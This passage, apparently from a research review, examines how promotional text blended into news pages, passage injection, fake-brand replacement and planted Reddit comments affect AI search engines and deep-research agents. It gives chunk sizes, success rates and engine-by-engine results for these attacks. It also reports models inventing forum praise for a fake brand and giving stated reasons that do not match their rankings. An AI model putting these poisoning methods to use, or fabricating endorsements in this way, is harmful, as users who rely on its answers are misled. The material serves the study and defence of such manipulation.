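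Other research has found the same preference for text near the start of a document. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) inserted irrelevant text into documents or removed some of the original. Changes at the start lowered a document's similarity to its original version by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) placed a sentence containing the answer at different points in otherwise unhelpful text, and every model it tested gave lower scores when the sentence came later.

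Training is one likely cause of the bias. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) summarises earlier work reporting that the bias first appears when embedding models learn to match related texts, and that further training on MS MARCO strengthens it. Relevant material in MS MARCO tends to come at the start of passages, so a model trained on it could learn to neglect the rest.

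Whatever its cause, the bias means that an advertisement near the end of the bridge story adds less to the page's vector. The advertisement therefore does less harm to the story's ranking, but a vector search for bicycle lights is also even less likely to find the page.

### Matching the segment to the host

Parry and colleagues also tested whether an advertisement does less damage when its wording fits the surrounding text. They started with five sentences that Wikipedia editors had rejected as promotional, on subjects such as Finlandia vodka and Honda motorcycles. They then had the language models Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 write new sentences that promoted the same things using important words from each passage.

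| Ranking method | Places lost with a fixed sentence at the end | Places lost with a matched sentence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.0 | 10.5 to 12.3 |
| monoT5 | 4.6 | 1.6 to 1.8 |
| Contriever | 4.4 | 2.8 to 3.1 |
| ColBERT | 3.2 | 1.7 to 1.9 |

Matching the wording reduced the loss for every method, and by more than half for monoT5. But when the sentence came before the passage, matching its wording made almost no difference for ColBERT, where the loss was between 9.5 and 9.9 places either way.

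The matched sentences varied a lot in quality. A sentence recommending Honda motorcycles for exploring the Isle of Man reads naturally in a passage about the island. In a passage about sous vide cooking, a model wrote that Finlandia vodka "helps you create the perfect plastic bag". A ranking model might not detect such a sentence, but a human reader would notice it immediately. The Halvern 3 advertisement is easier to blend in because the bridge stays open to cyclists and the advertisement already mentions commuters who use the bridge.

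All these losses are probably larger than they would be for a news story, because MS MARCO passages are very short. Chen, He and colleagues report an average of 336 characters for these passages and 8,295 for the documents about recent events in one of their own collections. The longest of the five Wikipedia sentences, at 120 characters, would make an average MS MARCO passage 36% longer but an average document about recent events only 1.4% longer. In the BM25 example with three matches, the 36% increase lowers the word's contribution by about 7%, and the 1.4% increase lowers it by about 0.3%. One promotional sentence would therefore probably hardly change the ranking of a full-length news story for questions about the news.

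### What happens when the engine splits the page

Developers usually call the passages of a split page "chunks". Chunking can help or hurt a promotional segment, depending on where the page is divided. A chunk that contains only the advertisement matches a product question well, but it lacks the news story that made the advertisement look respectable and brought it up in searches about the bridge. A chunk that contains both is more likely to be retrieved when someone asks about the bridge, and the language model would then receive the advertisement along with the news.

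The vector example can show how much the size of the chunks matters. The page again has 800 tokens, 80 of them advertising.

| Text that the vector represents | Promotion's share | Similarity to the news topic | Similarity to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole page | 10% | 0.994 | 0.110 |
| 512-token chunk containing the whole advertisement | 16% | 0.983 | 0.182 |
| 128-token chunk containing half of it | 31% | 0.910 | 0.414 |
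| 128-token chunk containing all of it | 63% | 0.514 | 0.857 |

The inserted advertisement has little effect on retrieval when the page is split into 512-token chunks. With 128-token chunks, the page could become a serious candidate for a question about bicycle lights, but only if no chunk boundary splits the advertisement. A page's publisher can't see where an engine will place those boundaries.

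Common settings are closer to the larger size. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) lists several for tools that developers use to build retrieval systems. Google Agent Search limits chunks to 500 tokens by default, and Microsoft's Azure AI Search recommends 512 tokens, with each chunk repeating a quarter of the one before. Google's RAG Engine and LlamaIndex's sentence splitter both default to 1,024 tokens, so the whole bridge story would fit into one chunk. However, *Confundo* (2026) used 128-token chunks and describes smaller sizes as preferable in practice. None of this establishes how consumer AI search engines divide articles into chunks.

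No published test seems to have split a news story with an inserted advertisement into chunks and measured what a search then found. The closest evidence about the host story comes from the padding test by Sun and colleagues. When they gave each section its own vector and scored a document by its best section, adding eight unrelated sections did not hurt retrieval. An engine that works this way should find the bridge story for bridge questions just as easily with the advertisement in it, as long as the story's main sections stay free of advertising.

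Planted text that depends on the whole document can match a question much less closely when the document is split into small chunks. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three existing attacks that plant documents containing false answers. When they split each document into chunks of 128 characters, or about 20 words, the best chunk typically kept only 30% to 34% of the whole document's similarity to the question. With chunks of 512 characters, it kept roughly 70%.

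In later tests on complete systems, the attacks succeeded between 84% and 96% of the time without chunking or reranking, and between 12% and 37% of the time when the systems used both. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of chunking from that of reranking, which favours passages that answer the question directly.

*Poisoning the Neighborhood* found almost no effect from chunking. In a collection of 500,000 documents, its planted documents appeared in the results for 88.7% of questions, and for 89.0% after the researchers split everything into overlapping 512-token chunks. The two papers' results conflict less than they appear to, because a 512-token chunk holds roughly sixteen times as much text as a 128-character one. The larger chunks may well have left most of the planted material intact.

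Both papers tested whole planted documents written to answer the target question. An advertisement in a news story is instead short and more or less complete in itself. Three sentences praising a bicycle light could stay intact in a modest-sized chunk, but a false claim that relies on several paragraphs of support might not. Chunks of 20 words would split the advertisement too, and one of its sentences might then praise a product without naming it.

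Very small chunks can also hurt retrieval by separating sentences from the context that explains them. Lyu and colleagues represented each document by the average of its chunks' vectors. With chunks of 128 tokens, their best model did slightly worse overall than with a single vector for the whole text, and with 1,024 tokens it did much better.

Some systems restore part of each chunk's context. Sun and colleagues put the document's name and description in front of every section before computing its vector. A chunk about the Halvern 3 would then begin with a headline about a bridge, so it would match a question about lights less closely. In another technique, late chunking, the embedding model processes the whole document before the result is divided, so the surrounding text influences every chunk's vector. Nie and colleagues designed their own attack to withstand chunking. With chunks of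 128 characters, it succeeded about ten percentage points less often under late chunking than when the system processed each chunk separately, but it still succeeded at least 70% of the time.

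## How a promotional segment affects the answer the model writes

Even when an engine retrieves a blended page, the model may leave the product out of its answer. In the closest test with shopping questions, a paragraph promoting a fake brand put that brand into 25% of answers on average, with individual models ranging from 0% to 68%. Most of the evidence comes from questions that ask for a recommendation, where the answer has to name some product. Researchers know much less about what happens when someone asks only about the news.

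### Three kinds of altered page

Luo and Chen ran this test as part of FORGE, a benchmark covering 225 products in 15 categories, from phones to restaurants in Shenzhen. For each product they searched the web, saved the first ten usable pages and gave the same pages to 12 models, six closed commercial ones and six with downloadable weights. The questions were in Chinese and usually asked for the five products most worth buying.

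The researchers altered the three highest-ranked pages in one of three ways. Brand replacement, which they used for their main test, replaced the page's most prominent real brand with a fake name in the title, search snippet and text. Passage injection added a paragraph of 120 to 180 characters, in the style of a Chinese review site, to the middle of the text. Full synthesis replaced the whole text with an invented review. They compared the three methods on 75 of the products, five from each category. The table gives the fooled rates.

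| Model | Passage injection | Brand replacement | Full synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 19% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 3% | 29% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 47% | 24% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 7% | 31% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 19% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11% | 29% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13% | 35% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 49% | 85% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 44% | 60% | 100% |
| Ministral-3R | 51% | 67% | 99% |
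| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 41% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 35% | 99% |
| Average | 25% | 38% | 78% |

The 25% average for passage injection, the version closest to semantic confusion, doesn't describe most of the models well. The median rate was 12%, and the four models at the bottom of the table produced three-quarters of the answers that named the fake brand. Each model's rate is fairly imprecise because it is based on 75 products. GPT-5.4's 0%, for example, could reflect a true rate of up to about 5%. However, chance can't explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

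A different attack divided the models in a similar way. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, asked models to rank seven listings, such as beauty products or jobs. One listing stated truthfully that it did not contain some invented thing, such as a fabric called "blizyester", and a simulated search result then linked that thing to serious harm. This tended to move the listing into the top two for Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 and the Grok models generally ranked the listing no higher than they had without the planted text, and sometimes ranked it lower. Most of GPT-5.4's explanations did not mention the invented term.

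That study included Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026 and is newer than the version in FORGE. There seems to be little evidence about flagship models released since then. Models from the same company can also differ widely in how susceptible they are. Passage injection worked nearly nine times as often on Claude Opus 4.7 as on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Why an added paragraph usually does less

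For 10 of the 12 models, adding a paragraph worked less often than replacing a brand. Luo and Chen suggest that the real brands still on the page lead the model back towards products it already has information about. Full synthesis, which removes every real brand from the altered pages, was the most effective method for 11 of the 12 models, and this fits their explanation.

But they acknowledge that the difference may come from how often the fake brand is mentioned. An added paragraph mentions it only a few times, whereas brand replacement puts it wherever the leading brand used to be, and full synthesis produces a page entirely about it. The test can't separate the effect of keeping real brands from the effect of mentioning the fake one less often. Testing a longer paragraph with the same real brands would help, but they leave that to future work. Prominence may matter too, because an added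 paragraph doesn't change the page's title or snippet.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 named the fake brand more often after passage injection than after brand replacement. This is unexpected because passage injection leaves the real brands on the page and mentions the fake one less often, both of which should have lowered their rates. Some models may respond more to an added paragraph because it gives explicit reasons to choose the product, while brand replacement only attaches the fake name to what the page already said about another brand. Nobody seems to have tested this.

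If real brands on the page do protect the answer, a news story protects it less than a shopping page does. The bridge story mentions no bicycle light except the Halvern 3. But an engine answering a question about lights would normally retrieve other pages that mention rivals, and those could also protect the answer.

### The first page and repeated mentions

Luo and Chen ran their further experiments with brand replacement only, so the results apply less directly to semantic confusion. In one experiment, they asked the six open-weight models about 45 digital products and altered one page at a time. When they altered the first page, the models named the fake brand in 13% of answers on average, and the two most susceptible models did so in 27%. When they altered any later page, the average was between 1% and 4%.

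They conclude that a single altered page does almost no harm unless it ranks first. That holds for four of the models, but GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ministral-3R still named the fake brand in 13% and 11% of answers when the altered page ranked third. The order itself may not explain the result, since the page a search engine puts first may also answer the question better than the others. One of their defences gives some evidence that order matters, because rearranging the pages without editing them changed many of the answers.

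This makes a blended news page a weak instrument for shopping questions, where it would rarely come first.

Altering several pages had much more effect than altering one. The same six models named the fake brand in 36% of answers when the first three pages promoted it, in 50% with five pages and in 78% with all ten. The rates from altering each of the first three pages alone add up to only 19%, so repeated mentions apparently reinforce each other. A promoter who owns several websites, like the attacker that Chen and colleagues assume, could exploit this if the engine retrieved more than one of them.

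Answers that named the fake brand also tended to place it high in their lists. In the main test, 57% of them put it first and 84% put it in the top three.

### What the model already knows about a market

The models' knowledge of phones varied much less than their knowledge of local restaurants, and this seems to have affected how easily a fake brand got into their answers. In Luo and Chen's main test, the average fooled rate was 23% for phones and computers, 39% for cycling products (including bicycle lights), 60% for food supplements and 82% for restaurants.

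To measure prior knowledge, Luo and Chen asked the six open-weight models for recommendations without giving them any pages, then calculated how much their brand lists overlapped. Categories with more overlap had lower fooled rates, with a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories. The idea is that models agree on the brands they all know well, and that newcomers have a harder time displacing well-known brands.

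Agreement between models is only an indirect measure of their knowledge, and the fooled rate may also depend on the retrieved pages. In some markets, these pages mentioned many brands, with no clear leader. For the four models where Luo and Chen could make the comparison, the number of brands on the pages predicted the fooled rate somewhat better than the models' own knowledge did. A fake brand may do well in such markets partly because no better choice stands out across the genuine pages.

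A repeat of the test in English covered three categories with ten products in each. The categories ranked in the same order as in Chinese, with average rates of 43% for smartphones, 58% for skincare and 87% for restaurants in San Francisco. Eight of the twelve models stayed within ten percentage points of their Chinese results, but the rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and o4-mini rose by 35 to 40 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the fake smartphone brand in nine answers out of ten, compared with one in five in Chinese. These increases are hard to reconcile with the explanation from prior knowledge, since an American company's model presumably has at least as much prior knowledge of brands sold to English speakers as of those sold to Chinese speakers.

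A model has the least prior knowledge about a newly invented name. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), Guerra, Jobe and colleagues published one web page on each of 56 topics with little reliable coverage, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about those topics. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of answers, or 42% excluding pages on new sites that search engines had to discover unaided. Only about 27% of the answers that used or cited the content included a warning about it.

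These were whole pages, not text inserted into genuine articles, and the questions contained the terms that the pages targeted. Such questions resemble those of a user who has already heard of the Halvern 3 and asks whether it is any good. The promoter then faces no competition from other brands, whereas a general question about bicycle lights also brings up results for the established ones.

### Reasoning before answering

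Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The two models whose reasoning Luo and Chen could switch off both named the fake brand more often with reasoning on. Qwen3.5-9B named it for 57% of the 225 products with reasoning and 39% without. GLM-4.6V-Flash named it for 80% with reasoning and 72% without.

The evidence that switching off reasoning lowers the rate is fairly convincing, because nothing else differed between the two runs. The size of the effect is less certain. The same two models had rates of 46% and 73% in the main test, and their rates with reasoning off were only 7 and 2 points lower than that. Neither model is a large commercial one, so the result may not apply to the products most people use.

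When a model mentioned the fake brand in its reasoning but left it out of the recommendations, the reasoning had a median length of 7,983 characters, compared with 1,360 when the model recommended the brand. This doesn't establish that more reasoning would protect an answer, because rejecting a candidate may take more words than accepting it.

Luo and Chen's counts only partly support their conclusion that models resist by noticing the fake brand and rejecting it. Of the 647 answers in which the open-weight models did not recommend the brand, 307 mentioned it and 340 did not. Telling the models to distrust unfamiliar brands did not help overall, and it made several commercial models more likely to recommend the fake brand.

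A model's stated reasons can also be a poor guide to its recommendations. Davidson and colleagues compared models' explanations with the change in each listing's rank and found that they did not match in about 30% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 once described the planted search result as fabricated and still moved the listing up. Most models almost always recognised the invented things as fake when the researchers asked directly whether they were real, but hardly ever raised the possibility of manipulation while ranking. A false claim may therefore affect a model's recommendation even if the model can identify it as false when asked.

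Search agents can also look for independent evidence. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents that could run several searches and choose which pages to open. The agents searched a collection of 72,039 genuine pages and 770 planted ones promoting invented brands. Some of the planted pages were real pages with text added. The same false claim appeared in three forms: a bare assertion, a passage worked into a natural-looking guide or review, and a page that also offered ratings, certificates or reports as support.

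The agents became worse at recognising false evidence as it became more natural and better supported. Such evidence is close to semantic confusion, so the result suggests that surrounding an advertisement with ordinary text may make it look more reliable to the model, as well as helping it get past a filter.

Agents that ran their own searches recommended the invented brands less often than models that received all the pages at once. FORGE's fixed set of ten pages may therefore overstate the danger for such agents. But searching did not make them consistently better at recognising the planted evidence, so they may have avoided some fake brands without identifying them as fake.

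### Praise that the page did not contain

An answer can make a fake product sound better supported than the planted text did. For a question about screen protectors, Luo and Chen altered pages by replacing a real brand with an invented one called Langyu. Two models then made claims about Langyu that did not appear on those pages. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended it as a brand often suggested by technical communities such as V2EX, a Chinese internet forum, and DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that review sites and user forums frequently named it as a first choice.

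Luo and Chen counted 14 phrases that appeal to popularity or reputation. Depending on the model, answers that recommended a fake brand contained these phrases 1.5 to 11 times as often as answers that didn't. This doesn't show whether models invent more praise for fake brands than for real ones, because the comparison covers whole answers rather than the praise for each brand. Models may exaggerate the reputation of anything they recommend, which would still mislead someone who relied on the answer.

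The promotional segment on a semantic confusion page could therefore be quite restrained. The three sentences about the Halvern 3 say that commuters on one bridge like it, and an answer could turn this into a claim that it is well regarded by cyclists in general. However, Luo and Chen found the effect with brand replacement and did not report whether it also occurs with an added paragraph.

### Comments on genuine pages

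A promoter needs only an account on a site to post promotional text in a comment under a genuine discussion. In FORGE's searches, the top result for 52% of questions was a page that anyone could write on, such as a forum or blog.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested such comments on deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report with sources. The test used 176 questions in 11 groups, on topics such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Differently worded questions in the same group often led the agents to the same user-written pages, mostly Reddit threads, so an attacker could predict where to post without knowing anyone's exact question.

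The researchers intercepted the search results of three open-source agents and added text about a fictional product or service to the user-written page that came up most often in each group. They never posted the text. In the first version, the agents saw only search snippets of about 25 words, to which the researchers added about 13. In the second, the agents received full Reddit threads, and the researchers added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per group.

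| Agent | Altered snippet reached the agent | Report named the product when it did | Altered thread reached the agent | Report named the product when it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 35.7% | 52.5% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 75.6% | 40.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 61.7% | 29.7% |

In one case, text added to a Reddit thread praised a restaurant in Austin that doesn't exist. Co-STORM's report listed it after several real restaurants, called it "highly recommended" for authentic Mexican food, and linked to the thread.

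An advertisement can get into the report even when it is a very small part of the material. In the full-thread version, the added text made up between 0.5% and 4% of everything the agents received. In FORGE, by contrast, a single altered page outside first place had little effect. The difference may be partly because these agents process sources in separate steps, so a claim that enters their notes early can survive to the end. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received it. OmniThink, which uses only the three passages that best match each part of its report, named the product least often.

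All three agents used the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them come from how each system gathers and selects text. Using only this model also limits the findings, because it is old and small by current standards. Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant publishing false material on the live web. They did find that user-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's, so the opportunity for this kind of attack probably differs a lot between products.

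The length of the added text also affected the results in tests on one topic, cancelling an internet service. With eight words, the product appeared in 15% to 43% of the reports written by agents that had received the text. With about 21 words, it appeared in 100% of these reports for Co-STORM and 89% for STORM, and longer text brought no further increase. A single sentence may work about as well as a paragraph once it has reached the model, although the evidence comes from one small group of questions and very short snippets.

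The effect also depended on what was being promoted. When the altered snippet reached the agents, they named a fictional roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but a fictional cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models treat an unknown cryptocurrency more cautiously.

After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit community about supplements reported similar attempts. The researchers then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such communities, using a made-up supplement. The altered text reached the agent for 99 questions, and 46 of the resulting reports (46%) named the supplement, or 10% of all 460. The questions were more varied than in the main test, so any single page came up for fewer of them.

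### Questions that do not ask for a product

People who find the bridge story through an AI search engine will usually have asked about the bridge. No published test seems to have asked a model to summarize a single news story containing a promotional segment and checked whether the summary mentioned the product.

Stray text can damage a model's summary of an article. *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise* (2022) describes an experiment that added web addresses, emojis, computer code and random sentences between the sentences of clean articles. Code and random sentences did the most harm, and larger models did not consistently cope better. But none of the added text was promotional, and the largest model had 500 million parameters, far fewer than the models that write AI search answers today.

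The closest evidence comes from *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (Kriplani, 2026), which used 1,000 informational web articles on subjects such as health, travel and finance. It excluded product lists and pages that already named many brands. In each article, a language model rewrote one sentence to mention an invented brand once, without praising it. The brand belonged either to the article's own field or to a plausibly related one.

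The questions never mentioned the brand, and the model that wrote them had seen only the original articles. Half of them concerned a particular article's content and half its general field. A retrieval system then divided the articles into 256-token chunks and gave the ten best matches to one of five models. GPT-5-mini repeated the brand most often:

| Question | Field of the brand | Named when the altered chunk was retrieved | Named in all answers | Recommended in all answers |
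|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the article's content | Same as the article | 75.9% | 62.7% | 45.3% |
| About the article's content | Different | 71.3% | 56.4% | 33.5% |
| About the general field | Same as the article | 66.8% | 35.3% | 24.6% |
| About the general field | Different | 62.6% | 29.5% | 17.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B named the brand least often, in 40% to 54% of answers when the system had retrieved the altered chunk. The rewriting process included several rounds of checking, but a simple one-step edit was also effective. With that edit, GPT-5-mini named the brand in 67% of answers to the first kind of question when the altered chunk was available.

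These rates are surprisingly high for a single mention with no advertising language. They fit the idea that real brands on a page protect the answer, because Kriplani had excluded articles with many real brands. The questions probably raised the rates too, since half came directly from the articles, and answers to those would follow the altered text closely. A named brand was also less likely to be recommended than in FORGE. On general questions about brands from a different field, GPT-5-mini recommended the brand in 59% of the answers that named it.

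The bridge story is most like the articles that mentioned a brand from a different field. But Kriplani's mentions were each part of an existing sentence in the article, and the method was meant to keep that sentence's original meaning. A model answering a question about the bridge would need that kind of sentence, but it could leave out three separate sentences about a bicycle light without losing any of the news.

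## Tests on complete AI search engines

Most of the experiments described so far isolated one part of AI search, either finding a page or using a page the model already had. Chen and colleagues tested whole engines, from the user's question to the links in the answer. Semantic confusion got through more often than any other technique when they tried 1,000 real spam pages, but it did far worse than a page with no optimisation when they tested 450 websites they had built themselves.

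### A thousand spam pages that had worked on Google

Chen and colleagues started with 11,800 search terms: 2,499 from earlier studies that related to illegal or prohibited content, and 9,301 popular searches from Google Trends. They saved Google's top 50 results for each term, which makes at most 590,000 results, so the paper's figure of "over 500M" must be a slip. They then used automatic classifiers to detect five spam techniques and found 1,602 pairs of a search term and a spam page. They kept 200 pairs for each technique. The classifier for semantic confusion was the least accurate of the five.

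The other four techniques were keyword stuffing, cloaking, redirection (sending visitors from a reputable site to the promoted one), and link farms (networks of sites that link to each other to look important).

The researchers sent every term three times to each of nine engines, for a total of 27,000 requests. Four engines were commercial products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Komo. The other five were open-source systems that the researchers ran themselves, using GPT-4o-mini to generate the answers.

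They calculated a blocking rate for each stage, the share of pages that reached that stage but got no further. A page fails at the first stage if the engine answers or refuses without searching. It fails at retrieval if the engine searches but doesn't retrieve the page, and at the writing stage if the engine retrieves the page but doesn't link to it in the answer.

For semantic confusion, the average rates were 24.0%, 95.4% and 88.0%. So 76% of the pages got past the first stage, 4.6% of those got past retrieval, and 12% of those ended up as links in an answer. The overall blocking rate is therefore

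$$1-(0.76\times 0.046\times 0.12)\approx 99.58\%$$

| Technique | Blocked before searching | Blocked at retrieval | Blocked at writing | Blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic confusion | 24.0% | 95.4% | 88.0% | 99.58% |
| Cloaking | 19.8% | 97.6% | 91.7% | 99.84% |
| Redirection | 11.7% | 99.5% | 90.0% | 99.96% |
| Link farm | 13.3% | 98.7% | 79.2% | 99.96% |
| Keyword stuffing | 9.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
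| All five | 15.7% | 98.2% | 85.2% | 99.78% |

The overall figure for link farms looks like a mistake, because the rates for its three stages multiply to 99.77%. Semantic confusion is the technique blocked least often either way.

### Which engines let the pages through

Multiplying average rates gives a misleading total when engines differ as much as these did. The published percentages correspond closely to whole numbers of pages, so it is possible to work back to roughly what happened to the 200 semantic confusion pages on each engine:

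| Engine | Engine searched | Page retrieved | Page cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komo | 200 | 34 | 9 |
| Perplexity | 176 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemini | 124 | not visible | 1 or 2 |
| ChatGPT | 15 | not visible | 0 |
| GPT Researcher | 200 | 23 | 0 |
| Open WebUI | 176 | 12 | 0 |
| Khoj | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| STORM | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexica | 200 | 0 | 0 |

That makes about 15 citations from 1,800 combinations of page and engine, or 0.8%. This is about twice the 0.42% that the published overall rate implies, but still very low. The same calculation for all five techniques gives about 25 citations from 9,000 combinations, with 16 of the citations on Komo and six on Perplexity.

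The finding that semantic confusion "poses the greatest risks" depends on about fifteen citations, nearly all from two products. Cloaking had about five, all on Komo. The difference suggests that semantic confusion is the greater risk, but much of it would have disappeared if a few pages had produced the opposite result.

ChatGPT's perfect score rests on only about 15 pages, because it didn't search for 92.5% of the terms paired with semantic confusion pages. Citing none of 15 pages is compatible with a true citation rate of up to about 20%. Across all five techniques, ChatGPT skipped the search for 75.8% of terms. It refused for safety reasons in 31% of these cases and treated the term as a statement rather than a request to look something up in the other 69%. Users who type full questions would presumably trigger searches more often and lose this accidental protection.

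Gemini skipped the search much less often, for 16.3% of terms, and two-thirds of those cases were refusals. The only spam pages it cited used semantic confusion.

### What blocking at retrieval means

Retrieval accounts for most of the blocking, but a page can be missing from an engine's results for reasons unrelated to spam. The pages came from Google's top 50, while several of the engines use other search services and look at fewer results. An engine that picked ten of Google's 50 results at random would "block" 80% of them, whether they were spam or legitimate. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's results hardly overlap with Google's. Chen and colleagues didn't test the engines on legitimate pages from the same Google results, so there is no way to tell how much of the 95.4% reflects resistance to spam.

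The researchers attribute part of the blocking to query rewriting. When they sent the engines' rewritten queries back to Google, about 98% no longer brought up the original spam page. But even queries that the engines had barely changed brought it up less than 10% of the time. Spam rankings may be that sensitive to wording, or the pages could have dropped out of Google's results in the meantime, particularly since the researchers reported all 1,602 of them to Google at some point. They don't mention repeating the original queries unchanged, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

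The writing stage is more informative because the engine has already retrieved the page but leaves it out of the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that copied text makes a semantic confusion page look harmless, which gets it past spam filters but also makes it seem irrelevant to someone searching for illicit content. GPT Researcher and Open WebUI fit this explanation, since together they retrieved about 35 of these pages and cited none.

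### 450 test websites

For the other experiment, Chen and colleagues built blogs that each promoted a different brand of the same type of product. GPT-4o-mini wrote the basic text. Fifty sites used this text unchanged, and another 350 tested seven changes meant to appeal to AI search engines, with 50 sites each. The researchers chose some of these changes after noticing that pages that ranked higher in these engines than on Google tended to have shorter blocks of text, more images and more internal links. On the last 50 sites, they inserted a promotional segment into otherwise unmodified news content.

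All 450 sites were under one domain that the researchers controlled, and each carried a notice that it was for testing only. The researchers asked each engine ten times to recommend the product using only results from that domain. ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open any of the addresses, which left seven engines.

The published results give each group's share of all successes on an engine, not its success rate. Suppose an engine retrieved test sites 100 times, and three of those were semantic confusion sites. Their share would be 3%, but their success rate would be 0.6%, because the 50 semantic confusion sites had 500 chances to appear over ten runs. The test sites were divided into nine equal groups, so each group's share would be 11.1% if the type of page made no difference.

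| Engine | Plain pages, share of retrievals | Semantic confusion, share of retrievals | Plain pages, share of citations | Semantic confusion, share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Komo | 8.3% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Open WebUI | 9.1% | 2.6% | no citations | no citations |
| Khoj | 12.4% | 3.5% | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| STORM | 13.9% | 1.4% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Perplexica | 20.3% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |
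| GPT Researcher | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Semantic confusion never beat the plain page on any engine. It tied only where both had nothing.

These shares are also consistent with whole-number counts. Perplexity's, for example, fit 96 retrievals and only eight citations. The figures below add up the smallest totals that fit the shares for all seven engines. They are reconstructed, and they count a site again each time it reappeared in another run.

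| Type of page | Retrieved | Cited |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter paragraphs | 214 | 95 |
| Predicted search queries added | 199 | 72 |
| Extra level of subheadings | 134 | 72 |
| Plain page | 114 | 51 |
| Question-and-answer layout | 84 | 39 |
| More images | 74 | 34 |
| Links between test sites | 74 | 33 |
| More text about the product | 56 | 25 |
| Semantic confusion | 14 | 2 |

Four of the seven changes meant to help also did worse in total than the plain page. But semantic confusion was retrieved only 14 times, an eighth as often as the plain page, and engines cited it in two of those retrievals, compared with 45% for the plain page. STORM accounts for more than a third of the retrievals and over half of the citations, so these totals partly reflect how that one system behaves.

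The size of the gap probably exaggerates the underlying difference in relevance. Perplexity and Komo each retrieved about ten of the 450 test sites per run, so a page only somewhat less relevant than its rivals could be left out every time.

### How both results could be true

No experiment has varied the possible causes one at a time, so any explanation of the reversal is interpretation. The engines are unlikely to explain it, because Komo and Perplexity cited most of the semantic confusion pages in the spam experiment but retrieved none among the test sites.

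The comparison groups explain much of the apparent conflict. The spam experiment compared semantic confusion with four other kinds of spam and included no ordinary pages. Semantic confusion could be the most effective of the five and still do worse than a page that simply describes the product, since only about 0.8% of the semantic confusion pages got through.

The product a page promotes also seems to matter. Copied news text can help a gambling advertisement get past a filter, but the test sites promoted an ordinary product that did not need disguising, so the news text took up space with little benefit.

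The mismatch between news text and product questions probably best explains the poor result on the test sites. This is consistent with the vector example, in which a short advertisement barely moved a page's vector towards those of questions about the product.

Kriplani's retrieval results also show that the match between the question and the host article mattered much more than the match between the brand and the article. The retrieval system found the altered passage for 76% to 82% of questions about the article's content, but for only 45% to 48% of broader questions about the field. Whether the brand belonged to the article's field made a difference of only three to six percentage points.

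Two groups tested STORM with the same language model, so their results can be roughly compared. Zhang and colleagues added promotional text to search snippets of pages that were already on topic, and STORM's reports named the product in about half of the cases where it received the text. In the test-site experiment, STORM retrieved semantic confusion pages about five times in ten runs and cited one. The first test counted product names and the second counted links, but the difference in results is what one would expect if the attack's main handicap is that the host page is off topic.

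Restricting the search to one domain could have affected the result in either direction. It removed two possible advantages of a news page, because no site had a better reputation than its rivals and nobody asked about the news. It also made blended pages compete with pages about the same product, while on the open web they might face weaker competition for an obscure question. But the restriction also guaranteed that the engines would search among the test sites, which greatly helps any new website.

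Researchers could run a fairer test by putting the same promotional segment into an unrelated news story, a news story about the product category and a plain product page. They would then ask each engine about both the news and the product, without restricting the search.

### Links, search terms and the missing campaign

Both experiments counted only links to the page, which are an imperfect measure of an answer's content. When Chen and colleagues separately tested illegal search terms, illicit sites made up 0.92% of the links in answers on average, while illicit material made up 0.43% of their content.

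The comparison between spam techniques is also uneven, because the researchers tested semantic confusion, cloaking and redirection with illegal search terms, but keyword stuffing and link farms with popular ones. Popular searches bring up major news sites and other strong competitors, and a stuffed page is often unrelated to the term. Illegal terms probably attract fewer reputable pages. Keyword stuffing may therefore have failed completely because of the search terms as much as the technique. Cloaking and redirection are fairer comparisons for semantic confusion, which received about 15 citations, compared with five for cloaking and one for redirection.

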